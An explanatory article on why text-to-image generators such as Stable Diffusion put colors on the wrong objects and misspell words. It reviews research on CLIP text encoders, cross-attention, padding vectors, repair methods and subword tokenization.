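# What Binding and Spelling Errors Reveal About How Image Generators Work

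## What are binding and spelling errors, and how do image generators make pictures?

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a generator whose weights anyone can download, had two well-known weaknesses. The first was attribute binding, which means drawing each property in a prompt, such as a color, size or material, on the object the prompt assigns it to. Given "a red apple and a green bag", they may draw a green apple beside a red bag, or a red apple beside a bag with red patches. The second was spelling. Asked for a shop front with a sign that reads "BAKERY", they may draw a convincing sign that reads "BAKRERY", or one on which half the letters belong to no alphabet.

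Stable Diffusion's developers at CompVis list both kinds of error among its limitations in the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The model "cannot render legible text" and does badly on prompts such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. In *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Feng, He and colleagues (2022) show that Stable Diffusion drew a white bench and a brown building when prompted for "a brown bench in front of a white building". They call this an interchange of attributes. More often, one object's color spreads partly to another object or to the background. This is called leakage. Sometimes an object is missing, and its color may then appear on whatever remains.

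Newer generators such as OpenAI's GPT Image models make far fewer of these mistakes, but OpenAI keeps their weights (the learned numbers that determine what a network computes) private. Researchers had Stable Diffusion's weights, so they could trace its errors to particular parts of the network. With a closed generator, outsiders can study only the prompts and the pictures. If such a generator draws the apple, the bag and the sign correctly, does it lack whatever made the older one fail? The answer depends on what the parts are and how they pass information along, so it helps to follow one prompt from start to finish.

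### From prompt to picture by diffusion

A diffusion generator makes an image by removing noise from the whole picture in many steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design.

The text encoder is the network that turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers) for the image-making network. Before it runs, a small program puts the prompt into lower case, splits it into subword tokens, which are often several letters long, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "apple" usually becomes a single number, so the encoder doesn't receive its five letters. Stable Diffusion's program then adds a start marker and an end-of-text marker and pads the sequence to 77 tokens.

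The encoder is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained to match images with captions. The encoder's vocabulary has 49,152 entries. They trained on 400 million image-caption pairs in batches of 32,768. In each batch, they adjusted both networks to move each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions. The comparison used only one vector per caption, the one at the end-of-text marker.

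Stable Diffusion instead uses the encoder's entire output sequence, which has a vector for every token and marker, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains. This is a slightly odd use of CLIP, because training shaped the vector at "bag" only through its contribution to the vector at the end marker. The training goal didn't require the "bag" vector to represent a green bag in particular, rather than a bag in a caption that also contains "red" and "apple".

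The vectors mix inside the encoder, where each position takes in information from earlier positions but never from later ones. In "a red apple and a green bag", the vector at "bag" can therefore carry unhelpful traces of "red" along with useful traces of "green". The vector at "apple" can carry traces of "red" but not of "green". The end-of-text and padding embeddings come last, so they can carry information about the whole prompt even though they don't represent any word in it.

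On the image side, generation begins with random noise. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 color values. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a separate network that compresses pictures and expands them again, shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per location, which leaves 16,384. During training the developers added noise $\epsilon$ to compressed pictures, and the denoising network learned to estimate that noise from the noisy picture $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the encoded prompt $c$, by minimizing

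$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2 .$$

To make a new picture, the network estimates the noise and a sampling program removes some of it. This process repeats, often for 50 steps, and every region of the picture changes at each step. At the end, the autoencoder's decoder expands the result into pixels. The compression loses some detail, according to the model card, and thin strokes, such as those in small lettering, seem likely to be affected.

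### How a region can draw on the wrong word

The prompt enters the denoising network through cross-attention, the operation by which each image region draws information from the prompt's vectors. It happens in many layers, and at every step. The formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

Here $Q$ (the queries) has one row per image region, which the network computes from the current noisy picture. $K$ (the keys) and $V$ (the values) have one row per position in the prompt, and the network computes both from the text encoder's vectors, using a different learned matrix for each. The product $QK^T$ is a table of scores that measure how well each region's query matches each position's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax then turns each region's row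 of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, describe the result as a probability distribution over the prompt's tokens for each image patch. Multiplying the weights by $V$ gives each region a weighted average of the value vectors.

This formula has no term for grammar, so the information that "green" describes "bag" must either already be in the vectors or come from the learned match between queries and keys.

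A simplified example with invented numbers shows two ways it can go wrong. The prompt has only three words, "red", "green" and "bag", and the example follows one region where the bag is taking shape. Each value vector holds two numbers, the amounts of red and green, so "red" has (1, 0), "green" has (0, 1) and "bag" has (0, 0). If the scores are 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the region receives more green than red.

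| | Weight on "red" | Weight on "green" | Weight on "bag" | Red received | Green received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Scores for the two colors swapped | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Weights as intended, but "bag" has the value (0.5, 0) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

When the scores are swapped, the region uses the wrong word. In the last row, it uses the right words in the right proportions, but the text encoder has mixed some of "red" into the vector for "bag", so the bag still turns red. A real prompt has 77 positions and the values have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. Feng and colleagues suspect both causes in Stable Diffusion, and fixing one may not help with the other.

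### The same prompt, one piece at a time

An autoregressive generator makes an image as a sequence of pieces, predicting each from the prompt and the earlier pieces, much as a language model writes a sentence. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented example, Google's Parti, which is built from standard transformers (the type of network behind most language models). Parti's text encoder also receives subword tokens, up to 128 of them, from a vocabulary of 16,000.

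The picture needs a vocabulary of its own. A visual tokenizer supplies it: this is the component that converts an image into discrete codes and back into pixels. Its encoder computes a vector $\hat z_{ij}$ for each cell of a grid laid over the image. A quantizer then looks for the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook, and keeps only the number of that entry. *Residual Decoder Adapter* (2026), a paper on drawing legible text, writes this as

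$$x_{ij} = \arg\min_k \lVert \hat z_{ij} - z_k \rVert ,$$

where $z_k$ is the codebook's entry number $k$. Parti's codebook has 8,192 entries, and a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 codes, or 1,024 image tokens. The tokenizer's decoder does the reverse and paints pixels from codes. If no combination of codes can represent small letters sharply, the shop sign will come out garbled even when the generator has predicted every token correctly.

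Most such generators flatten the grid in raster order, row by row from the top left, as *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) explains. The probability of a whole picture $x$ given the prompt is then a product with one factor per token:

$$p(x \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, \text{prompt}) .$$

At each position, Parti computes a probability for each of the 8,192 codes and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the apple is on the left and the bag is on the right. Parti fills in each row from left to right, so it has already generated some patches of the apple when it reaches the first patch of the bag, and its prediction depends on those patches as well as on the prompt. It can't change a token after drawing it, whereas a diffusion generator can still revise every region at the next step. An early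 patch of the wrong color could therefore make that color more likely in later patches. Some autoregressive generators don't work row by row, but first predict a tiny version of the whole image and then finer and finer ones. One of these is Infinity-2B, one of three open models in Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*.

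Autoregressive generators also use attention. In Parti, image positions attend to the encoded prompt using the formula above. Other autoregressive generators put the prompt's tokens before the image tokens in a single sequence and apply attention to all of it. The toy errors in the table could occur in either design. Whether a generator is autoregressive also doesn't determine what kind of text encoder it has. Yu and colleagues pretrained Parti's text encoder partly on matching captions with images, the same task used to train CLIP.

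### Joint attention and hybrids

Diffusion generators have changed as well. In cross-attention, information flows one way, from a fixed set of text vectors into the picture. Stable Diffusion 3 replaced cross-attention with joint attention, in which text and image vectors form one sequence and update each other, as described in its technical report, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024). Text and image keep separate weights and interact only in the attention operation, where "every text token attends to every image token and vice versa" (from the textbook *Generative Models*, 2026).

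The vector at "bag" no longer stays as the text encoder produced it. It changes from layer to layer, partly under the influence of the half-finished picture. These changes could undo a faulty mixture from the encoder or introduce a new one. They also make the network harder to study, because a word no longer has a fixed vector whose effect can be traced through the layers. *HeadRouter* (2024), a paper on image editing, notes that the influence of words becomes "less explicit".

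A hybrid generator combines the two families: an autoregressive part plans the image and a diffusion part renders it. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) writes this with an intermediate plan $z$ between the prompt $c$ and the picture $x$:

$$p(x \mid c) = \int p(z \mid c)\, p(x \mid z, c)\, dz .$$

In *GLM-Image*, an open hybrid, an autoregressive network with 9 billion parameters first produces a compact sketch of about 256 tokens, then expands it to between one and four thousand. A diffusion network with 7 billion parameters turns this plan into the picture. It also has an encoder for glyphs, the shapes of written characters, so correct spelling may be due in large part to a component unrelated to the choice between autoregression and diffusion. One design in *Know, then Draw* (2026) uses planning tokens that carry only meaning and have no image decoder, so the diffusion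 part does all of the drawing. A mistaken red bag from a hybrid could therefore come from a bad plan or from a bad rendering of a good one.

### Behavior and mechanism

Here, "behavior" means what a generator draws in response to a prompt, and "mechanism" means the internal process that produces the drawing. The last two rows of the toy table have the same behavior, a bag with more red than green, but different mechanisms.

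Correct pictures are ambiguous in the same way. In the last row, the vector for "bag" contains red. If the score for "green" rises from 1 to 3, the region receives 0.16 of red and 0.71 of green, and the bag comes out green, which hides the text encoder's error without fixing it.

A researcher who has the model's weights can look for it directly. Feng and colleagues encoded two prompts, "a red apple" and "a green bag and a red apple". They replaced the shorter prompt's vectors with the vectors for "a red apple" from the longer prompt, then generated a picture from the same starting noise. The input no longer contains "green" or "bag", so if the swap adds green to the picture, the color must have come from the vectors for "a red apple". This is a simple case of activation patching, which means copying internal states from one run of a model into another to see which states cause an output.

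Other interventions need the same access. Chefer and colleagues measure how much attention each object's word receives and, between steps, nudge the noisy picture to increase attention to the most neglected word. Li and colleagues switch off individual attention heads (the parallel copies of the operation within a layer) or set the value vectors at chosen positions to zero. Such tests are useful because a large attention weight shows where a region draws from but does not by itself establish that the picture would change without it.

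None of this is possible through an API (application programming interface), which lets outsiders use a generator that runs on a company's own servers. An API user can reword the prompt, generate a hundred pictures of the apple and the bag, and count the mistakes. But the user may not know exactly what prompt the generator receives, because many current systems include prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands or rephrases the user's prompt before the image is made. The developers of *GLM-Image* recommend this step for their system. If it turns "a red apple and a green bag" into two long sentences, one for each object, the generator never receives the prompt the user wrote.

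## Why does Stable Diffusion put attributes on the wrong objects?

Researchers have traced the binding errors of early Stable Diffusion models to two main causes. The text encoder mixes words together, so the vector for one object can carry another object's color. Cross-attention can also deliver a word's information to the wrong part of the picture. Most of this work dates from 2022 to 2024 and used version 1.4, an old model that suits this kind of study because it often makes these errors.

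How often Stable Diffusion puts attributes on the wrong objects depends on what one counts. Feng and colleagues asked people to check pictures for prompts that pair two colored objects, such as "a red apple and a yellow banana". Both objects appeared in 34.5% of the pictures, and both appeared in the right colors in 19.2% of all the pictures. Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, took prompts from the same collection and asked judges whether color had leaked from one object to the other. The judges found an object at least partly in the other object's color 64.9% of the time.

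The evidence about causes varies in strength. Swapping vectors is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence than a match between an attention map and an error, which is only a correlation. Much of the remaining evidence comes from repairs. Researchers alter the model, find that the errors become rarer, and conclude that the alteration removed the cause, but this inference is weaker than it looks.

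### Colors from earlier words

CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, which blocks each position from using information from later positions. In "a yellow apple and red bananas", the vector at "bananas" can draw on "yellow" as well as "red". Feng and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion tends to draw yellow bananas for this prompt, and they attribute this to the mask. The prompt is a poor test of this explanation, though, because most bananas in the training pictures were presumably yellow.

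Their swap is a better test. It gave the prompt "a red apple" the vectors those words have in "a green bag and a red apple". Before the swap, the apple was red with a few yellow-green patches, as real apples have. After it, the picture had a large area of solid green. This is interventional evidence, but it is only one published example, with no count of how often the effect occurs. The new vectors also came from later positions in a prompt, and CLIP's vectors depend on position, although it's hard to see why that alone would add green.

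In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) blocked information from an adjective from reaching other positions at a chosen layer of the CLIP encoders in later Stable Diffusion models. Blocking it at the first layer raised the share of pictures that lacked the requested item by 58.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point at a middle layer. As a control, they blocked function words at the first layer. This moved the encoder's output 8.4 times as far but raised the failure rate by only 1.5 points.

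So the early mixing of words is necessary, because it gives "bag" its green in "a red apple and a green bag", but it also gives "bag" some red. Hong and colleagues compared the first layer's attention between objects and their own adjectives with its attention between objects and other objects' adjectives. A randomly chosen right pair scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong pair about 98% of the time in one encoder and 96.5% in the other. But the first layer seems to follow nearness much more than grammar. An adjective usually stands next to its own noun, and when they compared only pairs that were equally far apart in the prompt, the figures fell to 63% and 66%, where chance is 50%.

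A larger count of wrong attention comes from Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*. They didn't use raw attention weights, because a large weight on a small vector contributes little. They measured the length of what word $j$ adds to word $i$ in a layer:

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert_2 .$$

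The sum runs over the attention heads $h$. In each head, the attention weight multiplies the value vector $v_j^h$, and the matrix $W_o^h$ converts the result back into the layer's output space. It counts as an error in CLIP when the second object's word draws more from the first object's adjective than from its own. Over 780 color prompts, this happened 65.7% of the time in the last layer and 18.7% across all layers. For 582 texture prompts, the figures were 69.6% and 21.3%.

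T5, a text encoder trained on text alone, made fewer such errors than CLIP, even though Zarei and colleagues counted T5's errors in both directions. They did so because T5 has no causal mask, whereas CLIP's mask prevents the first object from drawing on a later adjective. The language model LLaMa3 also has a causal mask, but its last layer drew on the wrong adjective in only 1.5% of color prompts. A causal mask alone therefore doesn't force a word to take in the wrong color, so CLIP's training must also contribute.

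These counts are correlational, since they describe the encoder, not the pictures. The 65.7% figure is also less alarming than it looks, because adjusting the encoder's attention improved the pictures only slightly. Zarei and colleagues suppressed attention to the wrong adjective and strengthened attention to the right one in CLIP's last three layers, with settings they had tuned on five prompts. This raised the pictures' scores by just 2.93%, as measured by a vision-language model that answers questions about whether each object has its attribute. The finding by Hong and colleagues may explain the small effect. If most of an adjective's information moves in the first layer, blocking it in the last three comes too late.

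Contaminated words can't explain some errors. Given "a brown bench in front of a white building", Stable Diffusion drew a white bench. But "bench" comes before "white" in the prompt, and the mask keeps a word's vector from including anything from later words, so the vector for "bench" contains nothing of "white".

Later objects have more errors, as expected if earlier words contaminate later ones. In 220 pictures Hong and colleagues examined, all containing both requested objects, the second object's color was wrong or missing far more often than the first's. But they also found a separate reason for this. CLIP's vectors all lean toward one shared direction, and the vectors of later words lean further. This makes later words less distinctive, and errors on them more likely, whether or not an earlier color has leaked in. Rotating an item's vector toward the shared direction raised the rate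 of missing items from 27.3% to 35.7%, and rotating it away lowered the rate to 22.3%. Rotations of the same size in random directions made almost no difference.

### The vectors at the end of the prompt

The white may have reached the bench through the end-of-text and padding embeddings, which can carry information about the whole prompt. In the prompt "red chair", the words take up two of the 77 positions and the start marker takes up one, which leaves 74 end-of-text and padding embeddings.

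Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024), in *Magnet*, tested how much these vectors matter. They encoded each object with and without its color, for example "blue apple" and "apple". They then combined vectors from the two versions, keeping the color word's vector in place.

| Condition | Object's vector from | End-of-text and padding vectors from | Typical result for an unusual pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "blue apple" | "blue apple" | Right color, but the picture looks like a painting |
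| 2 | "apple" | "blue apple" | Much the same |
| 3 | "blue apple" | "apple" | Realistic picture, often without the color |
| 4 | "apple" | "apple" | Realistic picture without the color |

The color depended mostly on the end vectors. When they lacked the color, Stable Diffusion drew an ordinary apple or sheep, even though cross-attention could still use the word "blue" or "black". The object's own vector also had some effect. With "red cat" and "green car", the color appeared in condition 3 but not in condition 4.

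In a further test, Zhuang and colleagues divided the end vectors into three groups and gave the color to one group at a time. Only the first group, the end-of-text vector and the first 23 or so padding vectors, produced the right color reliably. When either of the later groups was given the color, a green car came out pale and a red cat lost its red. The early padding positions therefore seem to have the most influence on color.

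All of this evidence is interventional, but it consists of example pictures without rates. More importantly, each prompt had only one object, so a color had no second object to leak to. The experiment shows that the end vectors can put a color on an object, but not that they put it on the wrong one. For that claim, Zhuang and colleagues rely on correlational evidence from attention maps. In a prompt with a bird and a car, the maps for the two words didn't overlap, while the maps for the padding vectors mixed the two objects.

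An image-editing experiment comes closer to testing the claim. In *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*, Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024) tried to turn two objects in an existing picture into "a red diamond and a golden apple". To rule out other causes, they encoded the two phrases separately, so neither object's words could affect the other's, and took the end vectors from the prompt "a diamond and an apple", which has no adjectives. They also used masks to confine each phrase's attention to its own object. The apple still came out with diamond-like decoration.

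The end vectors were the obvious remaining route for leakage, because they belong to no single object and their attention still covered both objects. A shape leaked rather than a color, which makes sense because those vectors no longer contained the colors. This is again a single example, but it shows that putting every word's attention in the right place isn't enough to stop leakage.

Deleting the end vectors doesn't work. When Mun and colleagues replaced them with zeros or with the vectors of an empty prompt, picture quality collapsed. Feng and colleagues had earlier kept only the nearest padding vector, and the picture was poor but still had the general layout and meaning of the prompt. Stable Diffusion evidently learned to base much of a picture's overall plan on vectors that mix all the objects together.

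The repair by Mun and colleagues gives each object its own end vectors and confines them to the object's region. They measured leakage between edited objects as the CLIP similarity between one object's region and the other object's description, where lower is better. On 3,000 edits of 20 pictures, their method scored 15.28, compared with 16.69 for the best earlier method. But CLIP measures binding poorly. When Trusca and colleagues tested it on real photographs, each paired with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, it scored the correct caption higher only 63% of the time.

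### Attention in the wrong place

Cross-attention can go wrong even if every vector is clean. Feng and colleagues show a picture of a bear and a bird in which the bear has a beak-like mouth. In all five layers they examined, the attention map for "bird" covers both the bird and the area around the bear's mouth. They think the misplaced attention caused the beak, but the beak could also have caused the misplaced attention, and the maps can't show which came first. The queries come from the half-finished picture, so if a beak happens to form on the bear, that region will start to match "bird" better.

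The same paper contains an argument against its own explanation. For a prompt about a yellow kitchen with black and white floor tiles, Stable Diffusion put yellow on the tiles. Feng and colleagues then encoded the phrases separately and used the results only for the values, leaving the attention maps unchanged. The map for "yellow" still overlapped the floor slightly, but the tiles no longer had yellow on them. They conclude that inaccurate attention contributes little to the picture. One example, in which the misplacement was slight to begin with, is too little evidence for that conclusion, but it does show that cleaner values can remove leakage while the attention stays imperfect.

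Their method, which applies this separate encoding to every prompt, raised the share of pictures with both objects in the right colors only from 19.2% to 22.7%. One likely reason for the small gain is that the method keeps the full prompt's padding vectors and averages the new values with the old ones, which leaves much of the contamination in place.

Chefer and colleagues start from a different weakness. Nothing in cross-attention makes sure that every word wins some region. A word that wins none leaves no object in the picture. Their method, Attend-and-Excite, counteracts this by reducing the loss

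$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{s}\,\big(1 - \max_{\text{regions}} A^{s}\big),$$

where $A^s$ is the smoothed attention map for object word $s$. The inner maximum finds the region where a word is strongest, and the outer one selects the most neglected word. The method adjusts the noisy picture in this way during the first half of the 50 steps, since the later steps no longer move objects around.

In a survey, 65 people chose these pictures over those of three other methods, including plain Stable Diffusion, in about 77% of answers for prompts with two colored objects. Colors often improved too, although the method doesn't target them. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to mixing in the encoder. In "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the vector at "cat" already contains "blue", so once a cat appears, it tends to be blue. They also warn against reading too much into maps of neglected words. When Stable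 Diffusion drew a cat but left out the frog, the map for "frog" still highlighted parts of the picture.

SynGen (Rassin and colleagues, 2023) also acts on attention during generation, but uses the prompt's grammar. Trusca and colleagues describe its loss functions as making an adjective's map more similar to its noun's map and pushing both away from the maps of other words. They had people judge several methods on the same kind of prompt, and also tested additions of their own: a "focused" attention that lets an adjective act only where its noun does, and a separate encoding of each phrase. DeepFloyd IF, the last model in the table, is a diffusion generator that uses T5 instead of CLIP.

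| Model | Both objects in the right colors | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 20.7% | 64.9% |
| with focused attention and separate encoding | 22.2% | 56.8% |
| with Attend-and-Excite | 46.8% | 65.4% |
| with SynGen | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| with focused attention | 43.1% | 60.6% |

Attend-and-Excite more than doubled the share of fully correct pictures but did not change leakage, so neglected objects and leaking colors seem to be at least partly separate problems. SynGen produced correct pictures about as often and halved leakage. Since SynGen controls where the adjectives act and Attend-and-Excite doesn't, the position of the adjectives' attention probably matters a good deal for leakage. This is inferred from repairs, though comparing two repairs is more informative than studying either one alone.

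The DeepFloyd rows suggest that CLIP is not the only cause of leakage. DeepFloyd's T5 encoder draws on the wrong adjective less often, yet human judges found more leakage in its images than in Stable Diffusion's. Focused attention, which doesn't change the encoder, reduced the leakage by 12.4 points. Zarei and colleagues compared two versions of DeepFloyd, both with a T5 encoder. The version with the smaller first-stage image network scored 0.436 on color prompts, against 0.604 for the larger one. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.377. The image network clearly has a large influence of its own. Newer diffusion models change both the encoder and the image network, which makes their improvements harder to attribute.

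The two causes are also linked, because cross-attention computes its keys from the encoder's vectors, and a bad vector can produce a bad map. When Zarei and colleagues corrected the vectors without changing the image network, the attention maps also became more accurate, so a misplaced map may be a symptom of contamination in the encoder.

Trusca and colleagues tested their two additions to Stable Diffusion separately and together, which gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. They trained a vision model to judge whether a picture fits its prompt better than it fits the same prompt with the attributes swapped. Chance is 50%. Plain Stable Diffusion scored 59.1%. Focused attention alone raised this to 60.4%, separate encoding alone to 61.4%, and both together to 63.5%. Each addition helps a little, and their effects roughly add up. Most of the problem remains, perhaps because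 the additions are weak fixes or because there are other causes too.

### Familiar colors

One possible reason is that the model defaults to familiar color pairings. Trusca and colleagues found that all the models they tried did well on "yellow grass and silver fence", but only the models with their additions succeeded on "silver grass and yellow fence". The two prompts have the same words and grammar, but a generator that gives each object its most familiar color, ignoring the pairings in the prompt, will pass the first and fail the second.

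This was one example, but the encoder's vectors show a similar pattern. Zhuang and colleagues compared the vectors of 60 objects with and without each of seven colors. Some objects' vectors, such as those for "banana", changed much more for an unfamiliar color like blue than for a familiar one like yellow. The vectors at the end of the prompt varied less. These measurements are correlational, so they can't separate the encoder's contribution to the habit from that of the image network, which also learned from pictures of yellow bananas. The apples in their swap experiment hint that the image network contributes, because it made them blue but in a painting-like style unlike its usual photographs.

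Habit also makes the earlier examples harder to interpret. A yellow banana in response to "red bananas" could result from contamination by the word "yellow", from habit, or from both.

### Why a working repair doesn't prove the cause

Zarei and colleagues report the largest improvement in this literature. For each prompt, they started from CLIP's vectors and adjusted them until Stable Diffusion's image network, which they kept fixed, reproduced a set of good pictures. The adjusted vectors raised the score for color prompts from 0.36 to 0.75, for texture prompts from 0.43 to 0.73, and for shape prompts from 0.36 to 0.59. They conclude that CLIP's output is the main source of the errors.

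The experiment shows that the image network can draw these scenes if it gets suitable vectors. It doesn't show that CLIP's original vectors were at fault, because the adjustment searches for whatever input makes this network draw the right picture, and such an input may compensate for a defect in cross-attention. In the toy example of the green bag, a higher score for "green" similarly covered up a contaminated value. Zarei and colleagues also selected the good pictures with the same automatic score they later used for evaluation, which may have inflated the gain.

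Their simpler repair makes the ambiguity exact. They trained a single matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$, and replaced every vector $c$ from CLIP with $cW + b$. This raised the color score from 0.377 to 0.484. (A version that also uses the neighboring words' vectors reached 0.538.) Cross-attention then multiplies the new vectors by its own matrix $W_K$ to get the keys:

$$(cW + b)\,W_K = c\,(W W_K) + b\,W_K .$$

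The right-hand side applies a different key matrix to CLIP's original vectors and adds a constant. The same holds for the values. We can therefore describe this repair as correcting either the encoder's output or how cross-attention uses it. The pictures will be identical either way, so we can't infer from the repair's success which of the two was wrong.

Zhuang and colleagues attribute leakage mainly to the padding vectors, but their method changes the vectors at the object words instead, because the objects are hard to separate in the padding. It adds some of each object's own color to its word vector and subtracts some of the other object's. Of the objects that appeared, 74.0% had the right color, compared with 59.1% in plain Stable Diffusion. When the researchers reversed the signs, the objects swapped colors. This is good interventional evidence that the word vectors can control binding,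 but it doesn't show whether those vectors caused the original errors.

Repairs can still be informative when they help one model much more than another. Hong and colleagues built one that edits CLIP's vectors to strengthen weak items, bring each adjective closer to its noun, and move unrelated words apart. It raised the color score from 0.594 to 0.700 in SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion that uses only CLIP encoders. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, which also uses T5, the score rose only from 0.784 to 0.794 in the medium-sized model and from 0.777 to 0.783 in the large one. The small gains could mean that these newer models depend less on CLIP's vectors, or that their image networks already handle contaminated vectors well.

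### Does CLIP lack the information?

CLIP's text vector does contain information about which color belongs to which object, as Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) show in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*. They encoded synthetic descriptions of two objects and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the objects from that vector alone. The probes were right 99% of the time, while guessing would be right one time in 400. A probe can only tell a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere by using information about binding.

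The vector is close to the sum of one part for each object, and these sums account for about 90% of the variation between descriptions. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the part for one object and added the part for another, the probes identified the new scene 99% of the time. Subtracting both objects' parts reduced the probes' accuracy on objects to 4%. These direct changes to the vector show that the probes depend on those parts.

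However, a successful probe doesn't mean that the information is easy to use. The same kind of probe reached 82% on a text encoder with random weights, which had learned nothing about colors or objects. A trained classifier can recover the combinations from almost any network that mixes its inputs. CLIP itself also fails when it has to match pictures with captions that differ only in which object has which color.

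Uselis and colleagues think the difficulty lies in how CLIP builds each object's part of the vector. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the colors and shapes in a scene, and tested them on objects whose combination of color and shape was new. The predicted vectors usually contained the right colors and shapes separately, but were much worse at representing the right combinations, even when the network was large and had seen most of the other objects. CLIP seems to have something closer to a separate entry for each combination than a simple rule for turning "red" and "cube" into a representation of a red cube.

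Encoders of this design can learn a simple rule for combining colors and shapes. Similar pairs of encoders did so when trained from scratch on synthetic scenes, provided they saw enough of the possible combinations, which meant about half when there were 400 possible objects. The encoders that generalized combined colors and shapes by something like multiplication, which gives each combination its own result. Addition can't do this, because a red cube and a blue sphere have the same sum as a blue cube and a red sphere.

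This result applies only indirectly to Stable Diffusion, because Uselis and colleagues studied one vector per description, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the whole sequence, and their scenes were much simpler than ordinary prompts. Still, it suggests one reason why familiar pairs succeed and unusual ones fail. If CLIP encodes each combination in its own way, the image network has to learn to interpret each one from examples, and the training data contains many captioned pictures of green grass but almost none of silver grass.

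## Why do image generators misspell words?

Image generators misspell words for at least two reasons. Most text encoders process subword tokens instead of letters, so the encoded prompt may lack the spelling. Even when it includes the spelling, the image-making network can drop, repeat or merge letters. The best evidence for both reasons comes from one set of experiments at Google, which used encoders from the T5 family rather than CLIP.

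### Words without letters

The encoder might receive the word "bakeries" as two tokens, "baker" and "ies", numbered 5,214 and 901. (The split and the numbers are invented, since every vocabulary differs.) It uses each number to look up a vector in a learned table. The number 5,214 doesn't indicate that the token has five letters or begins with "b". If "bakery" has its own token, that token has a different number, and the numbers don't show that both words begin with "baker".

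Common words lose the most information about their spelling because they are usually single tokens. The tokenizer splits rare words into shorter pieces, sometimes single letters, which preserve more of the spelling.

A character-level encoder avoids the problem. ByT5, a relative of T5, reads text as bytes. Each English letter is one byte, so ByT5 receives "bakery" as 98, 97, 107, 101, 114, 121.

A subword encoder can still learn spelling from clues in its training text. The image network can also learn it from images that contain words from their captions, but this is slow. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's DALL-E 2, notes that each token would have to appear written out in the training images.

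### How much spelling an encoder retains

In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022), Liu, Garrette and colleagues first tested text models without any pictures. In their WikiSpell test, a model receives a word from Wiktionary and must output it with spaces between the letters. They sorted the words into five groups by their frequency in web text and took 1,000 test words from each. They trained T5 and ByT5 on 10,000 other words. In the main comparison they kept the encoder fixed, so the score measures how much spelling information its vectors already contain.

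| How common the word is | T5-XXL, encoder fixed | T5-XXL, encoder also trained | ByT5-XXL, encoder fixed | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 66% | 68% | 98% | 100% |
| 1–10% | 69% | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| 10–20% | 73% | 91% | 98% | 99% |
| 20–30% | 68% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Bottom 50% | 65% | 90% | 98% | 99% |

T5-XXL, the largest T5, misspelled a third of the most common words. Smaller versions did much worse. The base model correctly spelled 14% of the most common words and 29% of the rarest. Training T5-XXL's encoder as well raised its score on the rarest words from 65% to 90%, but on the most common ones only from 66% to 68%. Rare words consist of pieces that recur in other words, so a model can learn the spelling of a piece from one word and use it in another. But 87% of the most common words are single tokens in T5, and the single tokens in the test set never appear in the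 training set, so the model can't learn their spelling there.

PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, also reads subword tokens, yet it spelled almost every English word correctly after seeing only 20 examples. Liu and colleagues call this the "spelling miracle". They say it requires more than 100 billion parameters, although in their own results a PaLM with 62 billion reached 97% to 99% accuracy. The effect was weaker in other languages. In Thai, the largest PaLM reached 63% accuracy, while the smallest ByT5 reached 99%.

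It is unclear where this knowledge comes from. Liu and colleagues list possible sources on the web, including pronunciation guides, alphabetical word lists, typing errors and words spelled out with dashes, but didn't test any of them. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) trained small classifiers to predict a token's letters from its entry in a language model's lookup table. It concludes that these entries alone don't contain the spelling, which suggests that later layers supply it. An image generator that gets its prompt vectors from a large language model might therefore spell well despite reading subword tokens.

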